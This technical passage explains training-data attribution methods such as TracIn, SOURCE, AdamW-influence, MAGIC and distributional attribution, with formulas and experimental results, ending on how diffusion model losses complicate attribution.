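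Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the exact fall in loss among the examples in a batch. For a small step, however, the fall is approximately the learning rate times a dot product of gradients, which splits into one term per example. TracIn adds up these terms at saved checkpoints θ_c:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_c η_c ∇L(z, θ_c)ᵀ ∇L(z′, θ_c).

A positive score means z lowered the loss on z′. The formula assumes that each example is used once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It also takes both gradients at the same checkpoint, whereas the unrolled formula uses the query gradient at the end of training. A related method, Hydra, keeps the final query gradient and follows every step but, like this formula, drops the curvature factors.

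The linear approximation worked well for individual steps. On an MNIST network with 240,000 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. The choice of checkpoints mattered more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did, because gradients become small once the loss levels off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists relying on selected checkpoints as a possible source of inaccuracy.

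Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by looking for mislabelled images. They changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest, trained a ResNet-56 on the altered data, and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the same share of the rankings from influence functions and representer points contained less than half. All three methods used only the network's last layer.

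This is good evidence that TracIn finds label errors, but weak evidence that it predicts the effects of retraining. An example's TracIn influence on itself is a weighted sum of its squared gradient lengths, and a wrong label usually produces a large gradient. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time, while earlier methods estimate what would happen if the training set changed. The results differ when the data contain duplicates, because TracIn gives every copy credit even if deleting one would change almost nothing. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the copies together do matter.

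### Why a finite training run acts like damping

Ignoring later training makes TracIn's scores too large along steep directions, while the undamped inverse makes influence scores too large along flat ones. A simple calculation shows both errors. Suppose training takes K steps with a constant learning rate η, and the gradient of z and the curvature σ along some direction stay the same throughout. If z contributes equally at every step, on average over random batches, unrolling multiplies its gradient along that direction by

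η [1 + (1 − ησ) + (1 − ησ)² + … + (1 − ησ)^{K−1}] = [1 − (1 − ησ)^K] / σ.

The terms in the brackets on the left are the fractions that survive from the last step, the one before it, and so on back to the first. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, and omits the common factor 1/N.

| Curvature | Undamped inverse | Unrolled training | Inverse with damping of 0.1 | Dot products only |
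|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.34 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10 |

Training has converged along the steep direction, so unrolling agrees with the inverse. Early contributions have vanished, but a sum of dot products still counts them in full, which makes its result ten times too large. The inverse gives the effect of training until convergence, and coming within 1% of that along the flattest direction would take about 46,000 steps. The run stopped after 100, so the example had only about a hundredth of the effect it would have had at convergence.

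Damping of 0.1 gives nearly the same results as unrolling. In general, the matching value is

λ = 1/(ηK),

and for small learning rates the damped factor is never more than about 23% below the unrolled one. Training ten times as long reduces the matching damping to a tenth. The sum is the same as the one LiSSA computes, so the training run itself behaves like a LiSSA solver that stops early.

This also gives a way to choose the damping without retraining. Wang and colleagues used it for the influence functions in the main comparison of methods in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, and got damping values of 0.0017 and 0.00091 on two regression tasks.

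### SOURCE: a closed form for each stage of training

In a real network, gradients and curvature change during training. Bae, Lin and colleagues therefore divide the run into a few segments and treat both as constant on average within each one. Their method, SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation), needs two quantities for segment ℓ, which has K_ℓ steps, average learning rate η_ℓ, average curvature matrix G_ℓ and average gradient g_ℓ for the training example. The contribution that the example makes during the segment is

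r_ℓ = [I − exp(−η_ℓ K_ℓ G_ℓ)] G_ℓ⁻¹ g_ℓ,

and the matrix that carries an earlier contribution through the segment is

S_ℓ = exp(−η_ℓ K_ℓ G_ℓ).

The exponential replaces the product of K_ℓ identical factors I − η_ℓG_ℓ. With L segments, the predicted effect of removing the example is

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ Σ_ℓ S_L … S_{ℓ+1} r_ℓ.

EK-FAC makes this practical. SOURCE uses the same calculation as an EK-FAC influence function, but multiplies each rotated entry by a function of its eigenvalue σ, such as exp(−η_ℓ K_ℓ σ), instead of dividing it by the damped eigenvalue. The estimate averages over random batch orders, so it doesn't require knowing which steps used the example. With one segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence function with damping 1/(ηK), with gradients and curvature averaged over the run.

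The matrices S_ℓ measure how much of an example's effect later training erases. Suppose a model first trains on one dataset, then takes 100 steps on another at a learning rate of 0.1. About 99% of an earlier example's effect survives along a direction whose curvature in the second stage is 0.001, but only about 0.005% survives where the curvature is 1. The two-stage formula of Bao and colleagues also shrinks the effect more along steeper directions, but it multiplies the effect by μ/(σ + μ), where σ is the curvature, instead of by an exponential. With μ = 0.1, it retains 99% in the flat direction and 9% in the steep one, so the two methods can disagree strongly about pretraining data whose effect lies in directions that fine-tuning constrains.

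Bae, Lin and colleagues divided the training run into three equal segments and used six checkpoints. Computing gradients and EK-FAC matrices at each checkpoint takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary EK-FAC influence function. A version that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much. Both versions require checkpoints and a record of the learning rates, which developers do not always publish.

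### SOURCE against influence functions

The researchers tested SOURCE on networks ranging from 560,000 parameters to about 120 million (GPT-2). The table shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for a multilayer perceptron trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST. They trained the perceptron on 100 random halves of the data, ten times each.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
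| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

SOURCE with one model did as well as the influence function with ten. Hydra had the second-lowest score with a single model even though it follows every training step, so doing that is of little use unless the method also accounts for the effect of later steps. SOURCE also had the highest LDS on all the other regression, image and text tasks with one model, and on all but one, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with ten.

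The influence functions in this comparison used damping of only 10⁻⁸, far below the values that the training length implies. Some of SOURCE's advantage may therefore come from better damping. Damping does not explain all of it, because SOURCE typically had a higher LDS with three segments than with one.

SOURCE's advantage was larger for models that had not converged. Bae, Lin and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels in FashionMNIST, and 30% of the targets in a dataset on the strength of concrete, with random values, and trained for only three passes to avoid overfitting. On both tasks SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had beaten it on the converged models. SOURCE also beat influence functions on linear models, but its lead shrank as training continued. Because linear regression has no competing optima to complicate the comparison, incomplete training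 is the likely cause of the gap.

They also trained models in two stages. In one test, the first stage used digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and the second used digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, they trained a network on photographs, cartoons and sketches, and then on art paintings. The queries came from the second dataset, and the methods had to predict the effect of removing examples from the first. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the stages, so the researchers combined the two datasets for them. SOURCE again did best, and across the unconverged and two-stage tasks it usually scored higher with one model than the other methods did with ten. The researchers did not test a formula built for two stages, such as the one from Bao and colleagues.

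Wang and colleagues improved SOURCE further by replacing r_ℓ with its damped-inverse approximation and using ASTRA to compute the inverse more accurately, which raised the LDS in almost every setting. They found no evidence that a more accurate S_ℓ helped. It is unknown how well SOURCE would work for pretraining a large language model. Curvature and gradients may change drastically during pretraining, in which case SOURCE would need more segments, and each segment adds computation.

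### LESS and In-Run Data Shapley

The formulas above describe SGD, but most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep a running average of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divide the first by the square root of the second. If one parameter's gradients are typically 0.01 and another's are typically 1, an example with a gradient of 0.01 for both moves the first parameter about 100 times as far, but a dot product of raw gradients gives both parameters equal weight.

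LESS, which Xia and colleagues developed in 2024 to select fine-tuning data, corrects for this scaling. They first fine-tune a LoRA adapter on a small part of the data and save checkpoints along with Adam's running averages. For each training example z they compute Γ(z, θ_c), the update that Adam would make for that example at checkpoint c, and shorten it with a random projection. A few examples of the target task supply the query gradients. The score is

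LESS(z, z′) = Σ_c η_c cos(∇L(z′, θ_c), Γ(z, θ_c)),

where the cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, as TrackStar does. In instruction data, short answers tend to have larger gradients than long ones, so a plain dot product would favour them. LESS still ignores what later training does to each update, and a later section returns to evidence that gradient-based selection partly follows the format of answers.

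In-Run Data Shapley scores examples during training. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. The players are the examples in a batch, and the payoff is the fall in validation loss at that step. To first order, the examples' effects add up, so each example's Shapley value is its own effect, which is the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the validation gradient. Summing these values over all steps gives the same kind of score as TracIn, but without checkpoints.

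A second-order version allows for overlap within the batch. If v is the validation gradient, H the Hessian of the validation loss, and gᵢ the gradient of example i, its value at one step is

η vᵀgᵢ − (η²/2) gᵢᵀ H Σⱼ gⱼ,

with the batch size absorbed into η. The second term lowers the value of an example when the rest of the batch already moves the parameters in the same direction and the loss curves upward there. For the first-order version, the software adds validation examples to the batch and obtains the dot products from the activations and output gradients of a single backward pass, so it never builds the individual gradients. The scores count only the immediate effect of each step, and the validation examples have to be available before training begins.

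### AdamW-influence and three sources of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much it matters to use the wrong optimiser in the formula. Their reference is a controlled form of retraining. They leave one example out of one training step, repeat the rest of the run with the same batches, and record the change in validation loss. They sort the errors of an estimate into three groups:

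- configuration errors, where the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, for example another optimiser or learning-rate schedule;
- algorithm errors, from approximations such as treating the response to a small change as linear;
- system errors, from rounding and from processors that do not give identical results each time, which affect retraining as well.

The existing formulas could already use the recorded batches and learning rates, so the main configuration error left was the optimiser. Deng and colleagues corrected it with AdamW-influence. AdamW's step is

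θ_{t+1} = (1 − η_t w) θ_t − η_t m̂_t / (√v̂_t + c),

where m̂_t and v̂_t are the corrected running averages of the gradient and its square, w is the weight decay and c is a tiny constant. Leaving out an example changes both averages as well as the parameters, and the averages carry that change into later steps. AdamW-influence therefore follows the displacement of all three together, in a vector three times as long as the parameter list. SOURCE can also include an optimiser's scaling, but treats that scaling as fixed within a segment, so it does not capture how the example itself changes it.

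The backward calculation needs about three times the working memory and computation of the SGD version. Both versions use a matrix with at least as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so they have to shorten the gradients. Deng and colleagues keep only the gradient entries for a random subset of parameters, because a random projection would mix parameters that AdamW scales separately. For language models, they average the scores from ten subsets. Both versions use the empirical Fisher as their curvature matrix.

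The table shows rank correlations with retraining for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
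| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the influence formula to the optimiser roughly doubled the correlation for the two language models. A control experiment supports attributing the gain to this match. When Deng and colleagues trained the perceptron with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula reached a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

These correlations are not comparable with LDS values, because the reference repeats the same run with one change and so has almost no noise from random seeds. The runs were also very short, at 48 steps for GPT-2, 64 for Llama and 78 for the MNIST networks. Llama's learning rate was still rising when its run ended, because the warm-up was 100 steps long. On MNIST, the best results come from runs that hardly changed the model. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 78 steps at a learning rate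 of 10⁻⁵ change a weight by less than about 0.001. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, a common default, even AdamW-influence ranked examples poorly.

### Why errors grow, and what that means for data selection

Once the formula accounted for the optimiser, nearly all the remaining error came from its linear approximation. At each step, the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line, which is less accurate when a higher learning rate makes the step larger. The error carries over from step to step, so estimates for examples used early in training accumulate more of it than estimates for those used near the end.

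In the MNIST experiments, error rose with the learning rate at every stage of the run and fell as fewer steps remained. For examples from the last few steps, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. The two effects combined in the GPT-2 experiments. Doubling the number of training sequences, which also doubled the steps from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. Hara and colleagues had found a similar pattern in theory. For non-convex losses, their upper bound on the error of the SGD formula grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even when the learning rate shrinks as runs get longer.

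Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each example. At each step, the leading terms are proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the displacement the example has caused. On the two MNIST networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured error. It requires no retraining, so it could help identify which scores to distrust.

These results favour estimating influence only a short way ahead when selecting data. Offline selection scores the data over a completed run and then trains again on the best part, so it relies on the longest and least accurate estimates. Online selection chooses data during training. At each step, Deng and colleagues drew a batch of candidates, used AdamW-influence to predict how much each would reduce the validation loss K steps later, and trained on the best ones. Setting K = 0 compares only immediate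 effects. A larger K accounts for more of the subsequent training but increases the error.

The model was Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on 1% of the Tulu3 instruction dataset and tested on questions in several languages. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The online methods used a two-step lookahead.

| Selection method | Full fine-tuning, half the data | LoRA, half the data | Full fine-tuning, 80% of the data |
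|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 1.955 | 2.175 |
| SGD formula, online | 2.029 | 1.810 | 2.055 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.868 | 1.939 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.764 | 1.933 |

Online AdamW-influence gave the lowest perplexity in each case, although its lead over the offline version was well within the margin of error with 80% of the data. The comparison does not include random selection, so it does not show how much any of the formulas improves on choosing data at random.

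The best horizon depended on the learning rate. On the MNIST perceptron, it was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps, the longest horizon tested, at 10⁻⁴. Deng and colleagues recommend tuning the two together. They add that offline selection can still be competitive or better when the learning rate is low or the run is short, because the estimates then stay accurate until the end.

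## Exact differentiation through training, and the effect of random seeds

The trajectory methods described so far skip most of the training run, approximate the curvature or shorten the gradients. Exact differentiation avoids all of this by treating training as a function from example weights to a query output and computing that function's exact gradient, called a metagradient. In short runs, the metagradient predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly, as long as the retrained models use the same random seed. In long runs it can overflow, and scores for small pieces of training data hardly carry over from one seed to another.

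### Differentiating a training run

Let w hold one weight for each training example, where 1 means ordinary use and 0 means removal. Let s_t be the training state at step t, which consists of the parameters and, for Adam, its running averages. Each step computes

s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w),

and the query f depends on the final state s_T. The metagradient is the derivative of f with respect to w when every weight is 1. It comes from the chain rule, applied backward through the run:

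1. Set a vector Δ to the gradient of the query with respect to the final state.
2. Go from the last step to the first. At each step, take the dot product of Δ and h_t(s_t, w), holding Δ constant. Add its derivative with respect to w to the scores, then replace Δ with its derivative with respect to s_t.

At the end, the predicted effect of deleting an example is its score with the sign reversed. For plain SGD, this method is the backward calculation of Hara and colleagues, but it works for any optimiser with differentiable steps.

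Exact differentiation through training is difficult because of the storage it requires. Ordinary differentiation software saves the result of every operation, which would take terabytes even for training on MNIST. Differentiating one step at a time reduces what is needed to the training state at every step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm called REPLAY that saves a few of these states and recomputes the others. This works if training is deterministic, because rerunning it from a saved state then gives exactly the same later states.

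Suppose a run has 1,000 steps. REPLAY first saves every 100th state. To go backward through the last 100 steps, it reruns them from state 900 and saves every tenth state, then reruns the last ten from state 990 and saves them all. After differentiating through those ten steps, it deletes their states and reruns the ten before them. If each level divides its stretch of training into k parts, a run of T steps requires about k log_k T saved states and 1 + log_k T training runs, which is 30 states and four runs in this example. For the run of 100,000 steps with 7 billion parameters in the previous section, k = 10 would reduce the stored parameters from 1.4 petabytes to 0.7 terabytes but would require six training runs.

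Each training step contains a gradient, so differentiating through it requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation also needed 32-bit arithmetic and could not use the specialised software that speeds up attention layers, but they computed metagradients for models of up to 2 billion parameters.

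### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative is useful only if the function is nearly linear over the changes of interest. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training procedures are often infinite, and generally unhelpful even when finite. A slight change in the data weights can change the whole course of such a training run, so the derivative at one point is a poor predictor of the output nearby.

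They call a training procedure metasmooth if its metagradient changes slowly as the data change. To measure this, they train three models: one on the original data, one on slightly perturbed data, and one on data with twice the perturbation. They then check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third, giving more weight to parameters that move further. Three changes made the training of a ResNet-9 more metasmooth: placing batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations) before the nonlinear functions instead of after them, scaling down the network's final output, and widening the network. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

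Adam needs a separate change because the square root in its update is very steep near zero. If the average squared gradient v is 10⁻¹², the derivative of √v is 500,000. Adding 10⁻⁶ to v inside the root reduces the derivative to about 500.

Metagradients require smooth training, so they describe a slightly modified procedure, and a developer cannot apply them directly to a finished model trained in a non-smooth way. Some of the information still transfers. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images to damage the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% under smooth training, and from 92.8% to 82.6% when they used the same images in a standard procedure.

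### MAGIC and its price

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, applied REPLAY to data attribution. They also changed the question. Usually, a method has to predict models that start from new random parameters and see the data in a new order. If f varies from run to run, the expected squared error of any prediction splits into two parts:

average of (prediction − f)² = (prediction − average of f)² + variance of f.

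No method can reduce the second part, because it comes from the seed, not the data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it from the task by fixing the starting parameters, data order and all other randomness. The task is then to predict how one specific model would have turned out with different data.

The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS), measured by removing small random subsets, mostly 1% of the data, and retraining with the same seed.

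| Setting | Training examples | MAGIC | TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, LoRA fine-tuning on instructions | about 270,000 | 0.97 | no better than chance |
| GPT-2, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 4,608 | close to 1 | below 0.4 |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, while Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the TRAK and EK-FAC predictions to plot them on the same axes. MAGIC's LDS fell as they removed more of the training data, up to 20%, because its predictions are linear in the weights on the training examples and the actual loss is not.

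The comparison favors MAGIC because it scores methods on predicting the effects specific to one run, which TRAK removes by averaging over an ensemble. The low scores therefore show that TRAK and EK-FAC cannot predict a particular run, but they may predict the average over runs better. The seed matters a great deal on this task. By the noise formula of Vary and colleagues, even a perfect predictor of the average would reach an LDS of only about 0.48 on CIFAR-10 if just one model, with a new seed, were retrained on each random half of the data.

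One metagradient scores every training example, but only for a single query, and in practice it takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. Attributing 500 queries with MAGIC would therefore take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for one CIFAR-10 query, but the computation time of those two methods hardly rises with more queries, while MAGIC's rises in proportion.

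### Measuring many queries with a few passes

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for many queries by combining them. The influences of n training examples on k queries form a matrix Y, with one row per query. MAGIC computes one row per replay, which is one backward pass through training with REPLAY. Differentiation is linear, so starting the replay from a weighted sum of query gradients gives the same weighted sum of rows. If the rows are similar, a few well-chosen sums contain most of the information in the matrix.

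After B replays, their method estimates each row by the closest linear combination of the B measurements. This requires the dot product of every unknown row with every measurement u. An extra pass forward through training provides these products for all queries at once. It computes how the final parameters would move if the example weights changed in the direction u, and the dot product of this movement with each query's gradient equals the dot product of u with that query's row.

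The best choice of sums depends on the goal. Suppose there are two training examples and two queries, the queries' rows in the matrix are (100, 0) and (0, 1), and only one replay is available. Measuring the first query alone recovers nearly all of the matrix, with a relative error of 1%, but gives no information about the second query. Dividing each row by its length and measuring the sum gives the direction (1, 1). This raises the relative error to 71%, but both estimated rows have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones. Ranking the effects of removing data depends on this similarity, not on the row's length.

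MAGE is the version designed to recover the matrix. It measures the combinations along which the query gradients are largest, starting with the largest, using the leading eigenvectors of the table of dot products between query gradients. SPELL is the version designed to achieve a high LDS. It begins the same way, then estimates each row's length from the measurements so far and uses these lengths to give all queries similar weight.

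Chen and colleagues tested the two on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 steps, and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of simple stories for 256 steps. Each table cell gives the relative error of the matrix, then the LDS after removing 1% of the data, for 500 queries.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | Language model, 50 replays | Language model, 100 replays |
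|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.82 / 0.39 | 0.73 / 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.32 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| One query per replay | 0.92 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.95 / 0.27 | 0.88 / 0.41 |

With all 500 replays, MAGIC's LDS is 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on the language model. With a tenth of the replays, SPELL reaches a little under 40% of those scores. It does better than the alternatives in the table, but fifty replays still take at least as much computation as 150 training runs. Chen and colleagues did not compare SPELL with TRAK or EK-FAC, which reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with a similar network in the MAGIC experiments, not far below SPELL's 0.34.

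MAGE can recover the matrix well and still have a low LDS because the rows differ so much in length. On CIFAR-10, the lengths ranged over more than eight orders of magnitude, and a quarter of 1,000 queries accounted for 99% of the matrix's total squared size. With 500 replays, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on that quarter and 0.35 on the quarter with the shortest rows, while SPELL had 0.76 and 0.59. The length of a query's own gradient predicts the length of its row almost perfectly, so a user can check for this imbalance before running any replays.

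*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to do most of the computation before anyone chooses a query. The method picks a random direction in the space of example weights and trains the model while treating the distance moved in that direction as an unknown, x. Every parameter becomes a short polynomial in x, whose coefficients contain the first and higher derivatives along that direction. After repeating this for many directions, a user can apply any query to the stored polynomials to estimate the effect of deleting a small set of examples. Because the polynomials include higher derivatives, the method does not assume that the effects of individual examples add up, and more computation can reduce the error. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² times the computation and storage of one model, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires the higher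 derivatives to shrink quickly, which Gunn has tested only on a minimal language model called microgpt.

### Overflow in long runs

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the rest covered arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and lines of code. The models were trained on problems that multiply and then add, and tested on 200 problems that add and then multiply.

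For a model with 86 million parameters, the backward calculation overflowed. The vector Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each of 30,518 steps, which multiplies it by a total of about 10⁵³ to 10⁶⁶. The largest number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If Δ starts near 1 and grows by 0.5% per step, it passes this limit after about 17,800 steps, working backward from the end of training, so the first 42% of training has no usable scores. In the actual run, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

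Arithmetic with a larger range would not solve the problem, because removing a passage of text cannot change a loss by anything like 10⁵³. A derivative of that size means that the linear approximation holds only for extremely small changes in the passage's weight. When Lee and colleagues instead capped the size of Δ during the backward pass, every score was finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, but each comes from 12 retrained subsets, which are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

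Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues continued training from a saved checkpoint on new data and attributed only those extra steps. They tested a model with 152 million parameters in four windows of 100 steps at different stages of learning. For each window, they retrained 48 times, removing 1% of the data each time. The median LDS was 0.86 in the window where the model first solved some test problems and 0.99 in the other three. A dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint reached only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows where they tested it. But this approach gives no scores for data used before the checkpoint, so it cannot replace attribution over the full run.

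On the smaller model, with 256 sequences per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Yet MAGIC worked on CIFAR-10 over 2,000 steps, and on the story model over 256 steps with only 16 sequences per step, so the usable number of steps evidently depends on the training procedure. The learning rate is one likely reason for the difference, since it was 40 times higher in the arithmetic windows than in the story model's fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues likewise found that the linear approximation gets worse with a higher learning rate and more remaining steps. Smoothing Adam by adding 10⁻⁶ inside its square root gave an LDS of 0.96 in one window where the unmodified optimiser gave infinite scores, but with 10⁻⁴ the model never learned arithmetic.

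### Which scores carry over to another run

Even accurate scores applied only to the run they were computed for. Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks in windows that differed in batch size, optimiser or smoothing, and the rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, so a block that helped in one run was about as likely to hurt as to help in another.

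Patterns across whole types of data did repeat, with arithmetic worked examples and single facts having strong effects, both helpful and harmful. Their share of the most helpful 5% of blocks was 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share, and the multiple was about the same for the most harmful 5%. Web text was rare in both groups until the model had mastered the task.

To test whether each type of data helps overall, Lee and colleagues deleted one type at a time and trained on the rest for eight passes, with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. It solved 126 without single facts, 139 without code and 144 without descriptions in words. The types rank in the same order by their share of the most helpful blocks, but with only four types this is weak evidence. Worked examples also had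 the same format as the test, so their effect may partly reflect formatting.

The instability matters less for explaining why a deployed model gave a certain answer, because that question concerns a single run. Selecting data for a future model requires effects that hold for a new seed, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-run scores over many seeds provides these. The number of seeds needed depends on how strongly scores from different runs correlate. If each run's scores are a shared signal plus independent noise, and two runs correlate at 0.05, the average of 20 runs has a correlation of about 0.72 with the average over all possible runs, and 100 runs raise this to 0.92.

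### Attribution over a distribution of runs

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for variation between training runs. Because starting points and batch orders are random, one dataset produces a distribution of models and therefore of query outputs. They define the distributional influence of an example as the difference between this distribution with the example and without it.

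The difference can be measured as a change in the mean, which the LDS tests when researchers average over seeds, as a change in the variance, or as the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose every model trained with an example outputs 0, while half of those trained without it output −1 and half output 1. Removing the example leaves the mean at 0, so the mean alone would show no influence, but the variance rises from 0 to 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 1.

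To estimate the new distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full dataset and shift each one by its own predicted response to removing the example. They compute this response exactly by following it forward during training. Let r be the rate at which the parameters move as the weight of example z falls, and g the gradient of its loss. Averaged over random batches, one step of SGD with learning rate η changes r to

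r + η(g − Hr),

where H is the Hessian. This takes memory for one extra vector, but a separate calculation for every example or group to be removed. REPLAY has the opposite profile, with one calculation per query that covers all examples.

This update also explains how influence functions can arise without convexity. If the parameters settle at a local minimum, r stops changing only when Hr = g. The solution is the influence function, r = H⁺g, plus possibly a component along flat directions. The pseudoinverse H⁺ inverts the nonzero curvatures and ignores the zero ones. The loss does not need a unique minimum, because each minimum where a run can end has its own influence function. Applying the formula at each one is therefore a natural way to shift a whole set of models.

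Instead of convexity, the formal theorem requires that the learning rate shrink toward zero at a suitable pace, that g have no component along flat directions, that training approach its minimum quickly enough, and that the parameters and r stay bounded. The overflow in the arithmetic run makes boundedness doubtful for language models trained from scratch. Training of these models also normally stops long before it reaches a minimum. If a run settles at a saddle point, r is expected to diverge.

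A second argument gives the same formula without tracking the steps of training. It assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameter values with lower training loss are more probable. When nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss, moving each model's parameters by its influence function is, to leading order, the best small shift for matching the distribution after a training example is removed.

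The experiments used small multilayer perceptrons. On a regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled training and by influence functions rose to about 90% late in training. The correlation was higher at lower learning rates. The query gradients had almost no component along flat directions, so the part of r that the influence function omits made little difference.

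The same task also showed how strongly noise affects leave-one-out tests such as those of Basu and colleagues. The correlation between the predictions and single retrained models was close to zero. It approached 90% when Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged the outputs over hundreds of seeds for each deleted example, even though the original and retrained models used unrelated seeds. On this small task, at least, noise in the single-model test had hidden sound predictions.

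They also generalised the LDS to rank subsets by their effect on the variance or by Wasserstein distance, using 20 subsets that each left out 10% of the data and 50 seeds per subset. The rankings differed considerably. On MNIST, only 11% of the subsets in the top tenth by effect on the mean were also in the top tenth by effect on the variance. Only unrolled training predicted changes in variance well. Influence functions did not, either with EK-FAC or even with the exact Hessian. In a separate MNIST demonstration, however, influence functions found images whose removal made the output vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed this.

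## Attribution for image-generating diffusion models

An influence function estimates how a training example affects a number computed from the model. For classifiers and language models, that number can be the log-probability of an output. The probability of a generated image is hard to compute for diffusion models, the networks behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, so researchers have to choose a substitute. The most obvious one, the training loss, has worked worse than some substitutes that have no theoretical justification.

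### A loss averaged over noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Each training step takes an image x, picks a noise level t (usually one of 1,000) and mixes the image with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The constant ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest, where hardly anything of the image remains. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. If ε_θ(x_t, t) is its prediction, the loss on x is

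L(x, θ) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

A diffusion model's loss is an average over noise, so its gradient is too. Each noise level in the average requires another forward and backward pass, so a per-example gradient takes 10 or 100 times as much compute as it does for a classifier of the same size.

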